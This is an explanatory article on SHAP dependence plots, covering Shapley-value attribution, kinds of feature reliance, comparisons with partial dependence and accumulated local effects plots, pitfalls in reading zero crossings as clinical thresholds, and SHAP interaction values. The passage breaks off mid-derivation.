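# SHAP dependence plots: choosing the features a model relies on, and the limits of the method

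## SHAP values and what it means for a model to rely on a feature

A SHAP dependence plot is a scatter plot that analysts use to see how a model's predictions vary with one input. Many then use these plots to decide which inputs deserve further study. The vertical axis shows the input's SHAP values, which are the shares of each prediction credited to that input. SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations, a method that applies a formula from game theory to a model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

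A predictive model is a rule that turns a list of inputs, called features, into an output, called a prediction. A model that predicts a patient's risk of death might use age, sex, blood pressure and body mass index. A learning algorithm adjusts the rule on past cases with known outcomes until its predictions come close to those outcomes. The resulting rule, called a fitted model, then stays fixed. In symbols, the model is a function $f$, one patient's list of feature values is $x$, and the prediction is $f(x)$. The patient's actual outcome, $Y$, may differ from the prediction.

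A linear model is easy to read because it multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results, so the number for blood pressure fully describes how the model uses blood pressure. Other models are too large to read this way. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) fitted a survival model with only 14 features, but it consists of 7,000 decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions) whose outputs add up to the prediction. No one can look through 7,000 trees and see how blood pressure affects the prediction, and SHAP values are one way to summarize it.

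### Dividing a prediction among its features

Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula behind SHAP values in 1951 to divide a sum that several players earn together according to what each contributes. What a player adds depends on who has already joined, so the formula averages each player's addition over every order in which the players could join.

With predictions, the features take the place of the players, and the sum to divide is the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. Start with no feature known, so that the expected output is simply the average. Reveal the features one at a time and note how far the expected output moves at each step. Do this for every possible order. A feature's SHAP value is the average of the moves that came with its own arrival. In symbols:

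$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$ for one case, and $N$ is the set of all $M$ features. $S$ runs through every set of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is the number of features in it. The term $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change from adding $i$. The fraction is the weight on that change. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With three features, the empty set has weight 1/3, each of the two one-feature sets has 1/6, and the set of both other features has 1/3.

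Lundberg and colleagues use a model with two features, fever and cough. It outputs a disease risk of 80 if a patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, learning about the fever first raises the expected output from 20 to 40, because half of patients with a fever also cough. Learning about the cough then raises it to 80. This order credits fever with 20 and cough with 40, and the opposite order swaps the two amounts. Each symptom's SHAP value is the average over both orders, (20 + 40)/2 = 30. The two values add up to 60, which is the patient's output minus the average output, 80 − 20.

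The same arithmetic gives the values for the other three kinds of patient:

| Fever | Cough | Output | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80 | +30 | +30 |
| yes | no | 0 | +10 | −30 |
| no | yes | 0 | −30 | +10 |
| no | no | 0 | −10 | −10 |

A SHAP value belongs to one feature in one case. It is measured in the units of the model's output and can be negative. For a patient with a fever but no cough, the fever's SHAP value is +10 even though the output is 0. This is the average of two effects, because fever raises the expected output from 20 to 40 if it is considered first, but changes nothing if the absence of a cough is already known.

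Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people find an equal split natural for the patient with both symptoms. They asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms as they saw fit. The equal split was the most common answer. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough. This mildly supports the equal split, but the group was small and the case was the simplest possible.

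### Three properties, and a fourth

The main argument for Shapley's formula is mathematical. Lundberg and Lee list three properties that a division of credit should have:

- Local accuracy: the average prediction plus all the SHAP values of a case equals the model's prediction for that case.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets no credit.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its credit does not fall.

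Older methods tend to lack consistency. Suppose a second fever-and-cough model gives cough more weight by adding 10 whenever it is present, whether or not fever is too. The output with both symptoms is then 90 and the average is 25. An earlier method by Ando Saabas assigns credit using only the order of the questions in the tree, which differs between the two models, with fever first in the original and cough first in the new one. It lowers cough's credit from 40 to 25, even though cough matters more in the new model. Shapley's formula raises cough's credit from 30 to 35 and leaves fever's at 30.

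Once the meaning of $v(S)$ is settled, Shapley's formula is the only additive division that has Lundberg and Lee's three properties and also symmetry, which gives equal credit to two features that add the same amount to every set of the others. Lundberg and Lee thought symmetry followed from consistency, but van Batenburg (2025) showed that it has to be added separately, in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. The counterexample is a rule that reveals the features in the same fixed order for every model. Suppose the output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. The rule gives the first feature 1 and the second 2, while Shapley's formula gives each 1.5. The rule still satisfies consistency because, unlike Saabas's method, it never switches order between models. The correction changes no SHAP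 values, but it means that the case for the formula rests partly on wanting equal treatment.

### Known and unknown features

The formula needs a value function, $v(S)$, to define the output when only the features in $S$ are known, because most models cannot run with inputs missing. Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from their overall distribution, regardless of the known values, and averages the outputs: $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. Conditional SHAP averages the outputs over the values that the unknown features take among cases that share the known values: $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. In the fever-and-cough example, both give 40 when one symptom is known, because the two symptoms are independent. Researchers disagree about which to use when features are correlated.

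The formula is also hard to compute directly, because the number of sets doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees by tracking what proportion of all the sets flows down to each end point of a tree. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for any model by running it on a sample of the sets and fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP explains a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce low-noise results on one dataset of kidney patients. TreeSHAP's speed is a large part of why SHAP plots are so common for tree models, because a plot needs a SHAP value for every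 case in the data.

### Four meanings of reliance

An analyst who says that a model relies on blood pressure could mean several things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish such meanings by working out when a feature would have no importance under each. Four of these meanings matter for choosing features.

A model has *output reliance* on a feature if changing that feature while holding the others fixed can change the output. This depends only on the function $f$. Raskutti and colleagues count a feature as irrelevant in this sense only if some function of the remaining features gives the same output for every possible input. The fever model has output reliance on fever because, for a patient with a cough, fever raises the output from 0 to 80. Fever doesn't change the output for a patient without a cough, so a model can have output reliance on a feature overall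 but not around a particular case.

*Accuracy reliance* means that the fitted model's predictions get worse when someone scrambles the feature, for instance by shuffling its values among the cases. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures it as the model's expected error with the feature scrambled, divided by its ordinary expected error. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. The ratio can fall below 1, for example when the model treats a feature as raising the outcome but the feature actually lowers it. Accuracy reliance requires output reliance, because errors cannot change unless outputs do, but a model can have output reliance without accuracy reliance. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a bad model that outputs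 the value of a feature with no connection to the outcome. The model's output depends entirely on that feature, but scrambling it does not increase the expected squared error, because the predictions already had no connection to the outcome.

*Refit reliance* means that a new model, fitted from scratch without the feature, does worse than the model that had it. The new model may do just as well if other features provide the same information. Raskutti and colleagues give an example with two identical features. Suppose these are two thermometers that always agree, and a model estimates the temperature of a room by averaging their readings. Changing one reading by 2 degrees moves the output by 1, so there is output reliance. Scrambling one reading makes the estimates worse, so there is accuracy reliance. But a model refitted without one thermometer can use the other and is exactly as good, so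 there is no refit reliance on either, though it would still be a mistake to remove both.

The same gap appears in real data, in milder form. Ewald and colleagues fitted a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to 731 days of bike rentals with 12 features, then ranked the features once by scrambling and once by refitting. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data were in the top six both times, but in a different order. In simulations in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), the refitting scores of two features fell as the features became more correlated, but their scores from scrambling in a fixed model did not.

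Refit reliance also depends on the kind of model. If one feature is the square of another and the outcome equals the square, a linear model predicts much worse when refit without the squared feature. A more flexible model can learn the square from the other feature and predict just as well.

*Causal influence* means that changing the feature in the world would change the outcome, regardless of the model. Warming one of the thermometers by hand may change the model's estimate, but it does not warm the room. A feature can also have causal influence without refit reliance. Suppose a drug improves survival only by lowering blood pressure. A model that already has the blood pressure readings gains nothing from a record of who took the drug. Raskutti and colleagues show that association and causal influence go together when the feature's values come from a randomised experiment. Most datasets that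 analysts explore with SHAP do not come from such experiments.

SHAP values most directly measure output reliance. The formula doesn't include the outcome $Y$, so an analyst could compute every SHAP value for a dataset with no recorded outcomes. In the bad model of Ewald and colleagues, the useless feature gets all of the credit for every prediction, and in the thermometer model each reading gets half. Researchers who also want to know about accuracy have to measure it separately. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), for example, reports SHAP values alongside the results of scrambling each feature 30 times. Researchers can also keep Shapley's averaging but let $v(S)$ stand for the model's accuracy, which gives SAGE values instead.

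Even for output reliance, Raskutti and colleagues point out that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero and still affect the output. A feature that adds nothing to any set of other features always gets a value of zero. But a feature can also raise the expected output when features are added in some orders and lower it in others, and these effects can average to zero for a given case.

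## How a SHAP dependence plot is drawn and how linear and U-shaped effects appear in it

In a dataset of 1,000 patients, blood pressure has 1,000 SHAP values, one per patient. A SHAP dependence plot shows each patient as a dot, with blood pressure on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Reading from left to right, an analyst can see whether the SHAP values rise steadily with blood pressure, fall and then rise again, or stay near zero.

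### Building the plot

The analyst starts with a fitted model and a table of cases, with one row per case and one column per feature. TreeSHAP or KernelSHAP then produces a second table of the same size, with a SHAP value in place of each feature value. To plot feature $j$, the analyst takes column $j$ from both tables and pairs the two numbers in each row. If $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in case $i$, and $\phi_{ij}$ is its SHAP value, the plot is the set of points

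$$\{(x_{ij}, \phi_{ij}) : i = 1, \dots, n\}.$$

Each dot shows one case, without smoothing or averaging, though some researchers add a smoothed line afterwards. The *scatter plot* page of the SHAP software's documentation gives the steps for a model that predicts from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. The example computes SHAP values for the first 1,000 people and plots the SHAP values for age. The dots rise steeply between the ages of 20 and 40.

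Lundberg and colleagues introduced and named the plot in 2018, using the survival model with 7,000 trees. The data came from 9,932 people in the first National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES I), a survey of the US population in the early 1970s. Researchers then tracked their survival for up to 20 years. Lundberg and colleagues plotted systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. In 2019 they repeated the analysis with 14,407 people and 79 features. The plot showed the risk starting to climb between 120 and 140 mmHg, which matched what doctors already knew. The journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

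For a model of a yes-or-no outcome, the vertical axis is often in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A SHAP value of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2. Two dots at the same height can stand for different changes in probability. If a person's risk would otherwise be 10%, doubling the odds from 1:9 to 2:9 raises it to 2/11, or about 18%. If it would otherwise be 50%, doubling the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 raises it to about 67%.

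Survival models use a similar scale, the logarithm of the death rate relative to a baseline. In the 2019 model, men's SHAP values for sex were about 0.6 higher than women's, which corresponds to a death rate about 1.8 times as high. Being 7 years older raised the predicted death rate by roughly the same factor.

### Other plots of a feature's effect

Lundberg and colleagues offered the plot as a richer alternative to the partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw a partial dependence plot, the analyst picks a value $v$, sets the feature to $v$ in every case, leaves the other features as they are, runs the model on all the altered cases and averages the outputs:

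$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(v, x^{(i)}_{\setminus j}\bigr)$$

Here $x^{(i)}_{\setminus j}$ stands for all the features of case $i$ except $j$. Repeating the calculation for a grid of values of feature $j$ gives the partial dependence curve. Without the averaging, each case has its own curve, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves at each value (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023, *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*).

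Apley (2016) proposed accumulated local effects plots in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. The analyst divides the feature's range into narrow intervals and runs the model twice on each case, with the feature set first to the lower end and then to the upper end of the interval that contains its real value. The average difference in predictions within an interval is the local effect. Adding up the local effects from left to right gives a curve, which the analyst shifts so that its average over the data is zero. Each case stays close to its real values, which matters when features are correlated. With 1,000 cases, the method takes 2,000 model runs for one feature, while a partial dependence plot with 100 grid values takes 100,000.

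The four kinds of plot differ mainly in what they average over:

| Plot | What it draws | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | One curve of the average prediction | All cases, with the feature set to the same value in each |
| ICE | One curve per case | Nothing |
| Accumulated local effects | One curve of summed-up changes | Cases whose own value is close to the point in question |
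| SHAP dependence | One dot per case | All sets of the other features, and the possible values of whichever ones are unknown |

A partial dependence or ICE curve can cover any feature value the analyst chooses, including values that don't occur in the data. A SHAP dependence plot has dots only at values that do occur. It also shows each case separately, so when a feature interacts with others, the dots at a given value spread out vertically, while a partial dependence plot still has a single line.

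### Models without interactions

If a model has no interactions, the SHAP dependence plot has a simple formula. An additive model is a constant plus one function for each feature:

$$f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_M(x_M)$$

Take interventional SHAP, and suppose the model knows the features in a set $S$. Each known feature contributes its own function at its actual value, and each unknown feature contributes the average of its function over the data. Adding feature $i$ to the known set replaces the average $E[g_i(X_i)]$ with the actual $g_i(x_i)$ and changes nothing else. The step is the same size for every set $S$. Shapley's weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of these identical steps is the step itself:

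$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - E[g_i(X_i)]$$

The SHAP value is the feature's own function minus its average. Conditional SHAP gives the same result if the features are independent.

In a linear model, $g_i$ is a coefficient $\beta_i$ times the feature, so the SHAP value is $\beta_i$ times the feature's value minus its mean, and the plot is a straight line. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) gives an example from a logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds, that predicts which customers will cancel their phone contracts. The SHAP values for how long a customer has been with the company fall in a straight line from positive for new subscribers to negative for long-standing ones. The researchers used the plot only to check that the direction made sense. A logistic regression would have given a straight line whatever the real pattern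 was, so the line is not evidence that the risk of cancelling falls evenly over time.

*SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) proves a related result for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The result applies to a feature that interacts with no other feature, even if the others interact freely with each other. Each tree then either splits only on that feature or never splits on it.

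- If a tree never splits on the feature, the feature's SHAP value from that tree is zero for every case, and the tree's partial dependence curve is flat.
- If a tree splits only on the feature, its output depends on one variable. By local accuracy, the SHAP value must be that output minus a constant. The tree's partial dependence curve is the output itself.

Adding up the trees shows that the feature's SHAP values equal its partial dependence curve plus a constant, so the two plots differ only by a vertical shift. Two cases with the same value of the feature therefore get the same SHAP value, and the plot completely describes how the output changes when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed. The proof covers both interventional TreeSHAP and the default version, which weights the branches of each tree by how many training cases went down them. Mayer notes that Friedman's 2001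 paper already contained a fast way to compute partial dependence for trees that is identical to a procedure used in TreeSHAP.

Mayer illustrated the result on 82,017 synthetic insurance claims for workplace injuries. The models predicted the final cost of a claim from ten features, including the insurer's first estimate, the worker's age and the delay in reporting the accident. One model had 484 trees with a single split each, so no two features could interact. For the features that Mayer plotted, the SHAP values ran exactly parallel to the partial dependence curves. An analyst can read effects off such a plot. For example, being female raised the logarithm of the expected cost by about 0.32, or the expected cost itself by about 38%, with everything else equal.

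The other model had 202 trees with up to two levels of splits. Mayer let all the features interact except the accident date and the worker's sex, and the two kinds of plot stayed parallel for those two. For the features that could interact, the SHAP values scattered vertically and no longer followed a single curve. Both comparisons used the logarithm of the cost. The match holds on the scale where the model adds up its trees, so it can fail if an analyst compares SHAP values in log-odds with a partial dependence plot in probabilities.

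### A line and a U

A small invented model shows what linear and U-shaped effects look like. Let

$$f(a, b) = 2a + b^2$$

and suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent and each has a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is additive, so the formula above applies. The average of $2a$ is 0, so the SHAP value of $a$ is $2a$. The average of $b^2$ is 1, so the SHAP value of $b$ is $b^2 - 1$.

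| Value of the feature | SHAP value of $a$ | SHAP value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | 3 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |

The dots for $a$ form a line with slope 2. The dots for $b$ form a U whose lowest point is −1, at $b = 0$. A case with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ has an output of 6. The average output is 1, and the SHAP values, 2 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, add up to the difference. The other plots show the same U, though its height can differ. The partial dependence curve of $b$ is $b^2$, the ICE curve for a case with $a = 1$ is $b^2 + 2$, and the accumulated local effects curve is $b^2 - 1$.

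The linear correlation between $b$ and the output is exactly zero. High values of $b$ go with high outputs, but so do low values, and the two halves cancel. An analyst who screened features by correlation would throw $b$ away, even though it accounts for a third of the variance in the output (2 out of 6). The mean absolute SHAP value does not have this problem, because it ignores sign:

$$E\,|b^2 - 1| = \frac{4}{\sqrt{2\pi e}} \approx 0.97$$

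The mean absolute SHAP value of $a$ is about 1.60, so $b$ ranks second but is still well above zero. A feature with a straight-line effect of slope 1.21 would have the same mean absolute SHAP value as $b$, so an analyst needs the plot to tell their shapes apart.

### When a linear model meets a curved effect

Whether features have linear or U-shaped effects also affects which ones a model uses. Lundberg and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a simulation based on their survival data. They first trained models on the real outcomes, then used SHAP dependence plots to choose one feature with a strong linear effect, age, and one with a U-shaped effect, body mass index (BMI).

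They then kept the real people's measurements but invented an outcome that depended only on age and BMI. Age always had a linear effect, from −2 to +2 in log-odds. BMI had an effect from −1 to +1, which they changed in eleven stages from a straight line to a full U with its lowest point at the average BMI. At each stage they trained two models on all the features: a boosted tree model and a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded coefficients towards zero. To measure how much each model used features that had no effect on the outcome, they added up the absolute SHAP values of everything except age and BMI.

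The tree model relied only on age and BMI, however curved the BMI effect was. The logistic regression began to use irrelevant features once the BMI effect was moderately curved, and used them more as the curvature increased. It couldn't fit a U-shaped effect, so it gave weight to other measurements that were nonlinearly related to BMI or age. This made its predictions slightly better than those of a logistic regression with only age and BMI. Up to a certain amount of curvature, the logistic regression was also more accurate than the tree model, so an analyst comparing only accuracy could have preferred it and concluded that several irrelevant measurements mattered.

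The same thing happens in the small example if the dataset also contains a feature $c = |b|$. A linear model fitted to outputs of $f = 2a + b^2$ has a coefficient of 0 for $b$ and about 2.2 for $c$, though $c$ is not in the formula.

The simulation was easy for the tree models because the outcome depended on two features that did not interact, and the models trained on exact probabilities with no random noise. The researchers had also chosen BMI because a plot had already shown a U. The result is therefore good evidence about the drawbacks of fitting a linear model to a curved effect, but it does not show whether a U in a SHAP dependence plot reflects a real U.

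### Where the dots cross zero

The dots for $b$ cross zero at −1 and 1, where $b^2$ equals its average over the data. The model's output is lowest at $b = 0$ and rises from there in both directions, so the crossings are not thresholds beyond which $b$ starts to raise the output.

The crossings depend on the data as well as the model. If $b$ had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the average of $b^2$ would be 4, the SHAP value of $b$ would be $b^2 - 4$, and the crossings would be at −2 and 2. A case with $b = 1.5$ would then have a SHAP value of −1.75 instead of +1.25, although the model's output for it would be the same. The bottom of the U would stay at $b = 0$.

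Medical researchers often interpret zero crossings as thresholds. *Early risk stratification of sepsis-related liver injury via machine learning* treated the points where smoothed SHAP values crossed zero as potential risk thresholds that could offer clinically useful cutoffs. *Evaluating non-linear thresholds and synergistic interactions in the comorbidity of preoperative insomnia* studied patients who become agitated as they wake from anaesthesia. It found that the SHAP values of the stress hormone cortisol crossed zero at about 400 nmol/L and suggested that this may be a critical level of stress.

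Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Interpretable Biological Age Estimation Using CatBoost and SHAP*, automated the reading of crossings. They used data on 24,983 adults from more recent rounds of the same US health survey, from 2011 to March 2020. They trained a boosted tree model to estimate each person's age from 44 features, mostly blood tests, and interpreted the estimate as the person's biological age. For people not used in training, the estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with real age and a typical error of 11 years. The most influential feature was blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood.

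For each feature, Sun and colleagues averaged the feature's value over the 5% of people whose SHAP values were closest to zero, and reported that average as the crossing point. The table compares the crossing points for the nine blood tests among the ten most important features with the tests' medians and means in the whole cohort.

| Blood test | Reported crossing | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
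| Urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | 13.4 | 13 | 14 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 96.2 | 93 | 103.1 |
| Variation in red cell size (%) | 13.3 | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Average red cell volume (fL) | 89.7 | 89.3 | 88.8 |
| ALT, a liver enzyme (IU/L) | 22.8 | 19 | 23.9 |
| Albumin (g/dL) | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Triglycerides (mg/dL) | 110.4 | 115 | 146.6 |
| Lymphocytes (1,000 cells/µL) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AST, a liver enzyme (IU/L) | 21.1 | 22 | 24.3 |

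Every crossing lies within about a quarter of a standard deviation of the median, as expected from the algebra for an effect that mostly rises or mostly falls. The crossing is where the feature's contribution equals its average contribution, which is usually near the middle of the sample. For a linear effect, it is exactly the mean. A crossing could coincide with a medically important level, but the procedure would return a number near the middle of the sample either way.

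The procedure also fails for a U-shaped effect. In the example with $b$, the 5% of cases with SHAP values closest to zero have $b$ near −1 or 1. The average of $b$ over these cases is about 0, so the procedure would place the crossing at $b = 0$, where the SHAP value is −1, the lowest on the plot.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. For each feature, Sun and colleagues list the range of SHAP values among the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. For lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, the lowest 5% run from −4.0 to 3.2 years and the highest 5% from 1.3 to 6.3. The lowest and highest 5% of the same set of values cannot overlap, so either the table contains an error or the researchers did not select the groups the way they describe.

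Sun and colleagues warn that their crossings are not reference ranges or treatment thresholds. *Development, internal testing, and external validation of an interpretable machine-learning model*, a study of blood clots after surgery in older patients, explains that such regions may depend on the structure of the model, the distribution of the feature and the make-up of the sample. In *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients*, a study of kidney injury from sepsis, the SHAP values for age turned positive at about 78. The paper cautions that an 85-year-old could still have a negative value because of interactions with other features. The crossing at 78 also reflects a sample made up entirely of elderly patients. In a younger sample, the same steady rise in risk would cross zero at a lower age.

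For blood urea nitrogen, the SHAP values changed sign at around 20 mg/dL in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, a study of patients who had surgery for fragility fractures, and at 13.4 mg/dL in the study of biological age. A doctor who used these values as thresholds would have two cutoffs for the same blood test. The difference may come from the samples, but the studies also predicted different outcomes with different models.

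For a feature with no interactions, an analyst can avoid the problem by comparing values with a chosen reference value. The SHAP value at $x$ minus the SHAP value at the reference $x_0$ is $g(x) - g(x_0)$, because the averages cancel. In the example, moving $b$ from 0 to 2 adds 4 to the output whether the standard deviation is 1 or 2. Bends in the plot are safer to interpret than zero crossings, because a change in the average moves all the dots up or down together and leaves the bends at the same feature values. In the kidney study, the SHAP values for lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, stayed low below about 2 mmol/L and rose sharply above it. If that rise is real, it is a feature of the model's function and would remain if the average patient changed. The researchers call it a point derived from the model, which is not enough on its own for a doctor to decide when to start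 treatment.

### Steps and sparse ends

Some bends and jumps come from the type of model. A decision tree gives the same output for all cases that reach the same end point, so its output changes only where it splits. Suppose a single tree is fitted to $b^2$ with two splits, at −1 and 1. Its best output in each region is the average of $b^2$ there, which is about 0.29 in the middle and 2.53 on either side. After subtracting the overall average of 1, the SHAP values of $b$ take two levels, −0.71 and +1.53. The plot then shows a low flat section between two higher ones instead of a U, and no dot has a SHAP value near zero.

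A model with thousands of small trees has many more steps, which usually blur into something like a curve. Single jumps can remain, especially where the data are sparse. A jump at 140 mmHg might mean that risk really changes there, or a few training cases might have led the algorithm to place several splits at that value. At the outer ends of the plot, the dots level off even if the true effect continues to climb, because trees treat all values beyond the last split on a feature alike.

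Data are usually thinnest at the ends too. Of 1,000 cases from a standard normal distribution, about 680 have a value of $b$ between −1 and 1, where the SHAP value is between −1 and 0. Only about three lie beyond −3 or 3, where it is more than 8, so the tops of the U's arms rest on very few cases. Extreme values also stretch the horizontal axis. In the data of Sun and colleagues, the liver enzyme ALT had a median of 19 and a maximum of 1,363, so a plot over the full range squeezes half of the participants into the leftmost 2% of the axis.

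The SHAP software draws a pale histogram along the bottom of the plot to show where the cases are, and it can make the dots transparent so that crowded areas look darker. It can also cut the axis off at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the feature. This makes the middle easier to read, but the hidden cases may matter most. For example, in the 2018 survival model, systolic blood pressure had a large effect only on a minority of people with very high readings.

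The range of the data also determines how much of a shape the plot shows. If $b$ had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, almost every case would lie on the right arm of the U. The dots would rise in a gentle curve that an analyst could easily mistake for a straight line, even though the model still contained the $b^2$ term.

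## What the plot shows when features interact

The dots for a feature without interactions form a single curve. With an interaction they don't, because the feature's effect also depends on the value of a second feature. In the fever-and-cough model, the SHAP value of fever is +30 for feverish patients with a cough and +10 for those without, so a dependence plot for fever would show feverish patients at two heights. With more features and continuous values, the separate heights merge into a vertical spread.

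### High blood pressure in younger and older people

The best-known example comes from the 2018 survival model. In its dependence plot for systolic blood pressure, people with the same high reading have clearly different SHAP values. Lundberg and colleagues coloured each dot by the person's age. At high readings, younger people's dots lie above older people's, so the model adds more to a younger person's predicted risk for the same high blood pressure.

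They suggested that high blood pressure is less surprising in old age, and that it may take time to cause fatal complications. They did not test either explanation.

The model works with the logarithm of the death rate, so an interaction in the plot can be reversed in the death rate itself. Suppose a high reading doubles a young person's death rate from 0.2% to 0.4% a year and raises an old person's by half, from 5% to 7.5%. The young person's dot is higher, but the old person's rate has risen by 2.5 percentage points and the young person's by only 0.2.

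Colouring the dots works well when one other feature causes most of the spread. Herbinger and colleagues note that patterns in the coloured dots become hard to see when the interactions are complex.

### Separating the interaction from the main effect

Lundberg and colleagues also introduced SHAP interaction values, which measure how much of a prediction comes from a pair of features acting together. For a pair $i$ and $j$, start with any set $S$ of the other features and compare the effect of learning $i$ when $j$ is already known with its effect when $j$ is unknown:

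$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = \bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

If the features don't interact, the two brackets are equal and the difference is zero. The SHAP interaction value is half the weighted average of these differences, where $S$ runs through every set that leaves out both features and $w(S)$ is its weight:

$$\Phi_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{S} w(S)\,\nabla_{ij}(S), \qquad w(S) = \frac{(M-2-|S|)!\;|S|!}{(M-1)!}$$

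The factor of 1/2 splits the interaction equally. Feature $i$ gets $\Phi_{i,j}$, feature $j$ gets the same amount, $\Phi_{j,i}$, and the whole interaction is their sum. The main effect of a feature is what remains of its SHAP value after subtracting its share of every interaction:

$$\Phi_{i,i} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{i,j}$$

For a patient with both fever and cough, the expected output is 20 with nothing known, 40 with one symptom known and 80 with both known. The difference is (80 − 40) − (40 − 20) = 20. Each symptom gets half of it, 10, which leaves a main effect of 30 − 10 = 20 for fever. The same calculation for the other patients gives:

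| Fever | Cough | SHAP value of fever | Main effect | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | +30 | +20 | +10 |
| yes | no | +10 | +20 | −10 |
| no | yes | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| no | no | −10 | −20 | +10 |

The main effect is now the same for every patient with a fever, and the interaction share contains all of the vertical spread.

For tree-based models, the software avoids going through all the sets by running TreeSHAP twice, once with $j$ always known and once with $j$ always unknown, and taking half the difference between the two SHAP values of $i$. Doing this for every feature multiplies the running time by roughly the number of features.

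Lundberg and colleagues split the blood pressure plot in this way. The main-effects plot had very little vertical spread. The plot of interaction values between blood pressure and age contained most of the original spread, and the two plots added up to nearly the original.

The separation is exact only when no more than two features interact at a time. Take a model that outputs the product of three independent features with mean zero, $f = abc$. The SHAP value of $a$ is $abc/3$, and its interaction values with $b$ and $c$ are $abc/4$ each. Subtracting the interaction values from the SHAP value gives a main effect of $abc/3 - abc/2 = -abc/6$, although $a$ has no effect of its own. The survival model used trees with up to three levels of splits, so it could contain interactions among three features, which could leave a small amount of spread in its main effects.

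### A bow tie

A simple product shows how much an interaction can distort the plot. Let $f = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. With only $a$ known, the expected output is $a$ times the average of $b$, which is zero. With only $b$ known it is also zero. The whole output therefore arrives when the model learns the second of the two features. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets

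$$\phi_a = \phi_b = \frac{ab}{2}$$

On the dependence plot for $a$, all the dots near $a = 0$ have SHAP values near zero. At $a = 2$ the SHAP value equals $b$, so most of the dots lie between −2 and 2. The spread is just as wide at $a = -2$, so the plot looks like a bow tie with no upward or downward trend. The partial dependence curve is flat at zero, so an analyst who looked only at that curve would conclude that $a$ does nothing. The bow tie at least shows that $a$ matters in some cases.

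Colouring the dots by $b$ shows that cases with $b = 1$ lie on a line with slope 1/2, and cases with $b = -1$ on a line with slope −1/2. The directions are right, but the slopes are half the true ones. For a case with $b = 1$, raising $a$ by 1 raises the output by 1, but the plot shows a rise of only 1/2 because the other half is in the SHAP value of $b$.

### When the dots rise and the prediction falls

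The direction can also be wrong. Keep $f = ab$ and the mean of $a$ at 0, but let $b$ have a mean of 3. With only $a$ known, the expected output is now $3a$. With only $b$ known it is still 0. Averaging over the two orders gives

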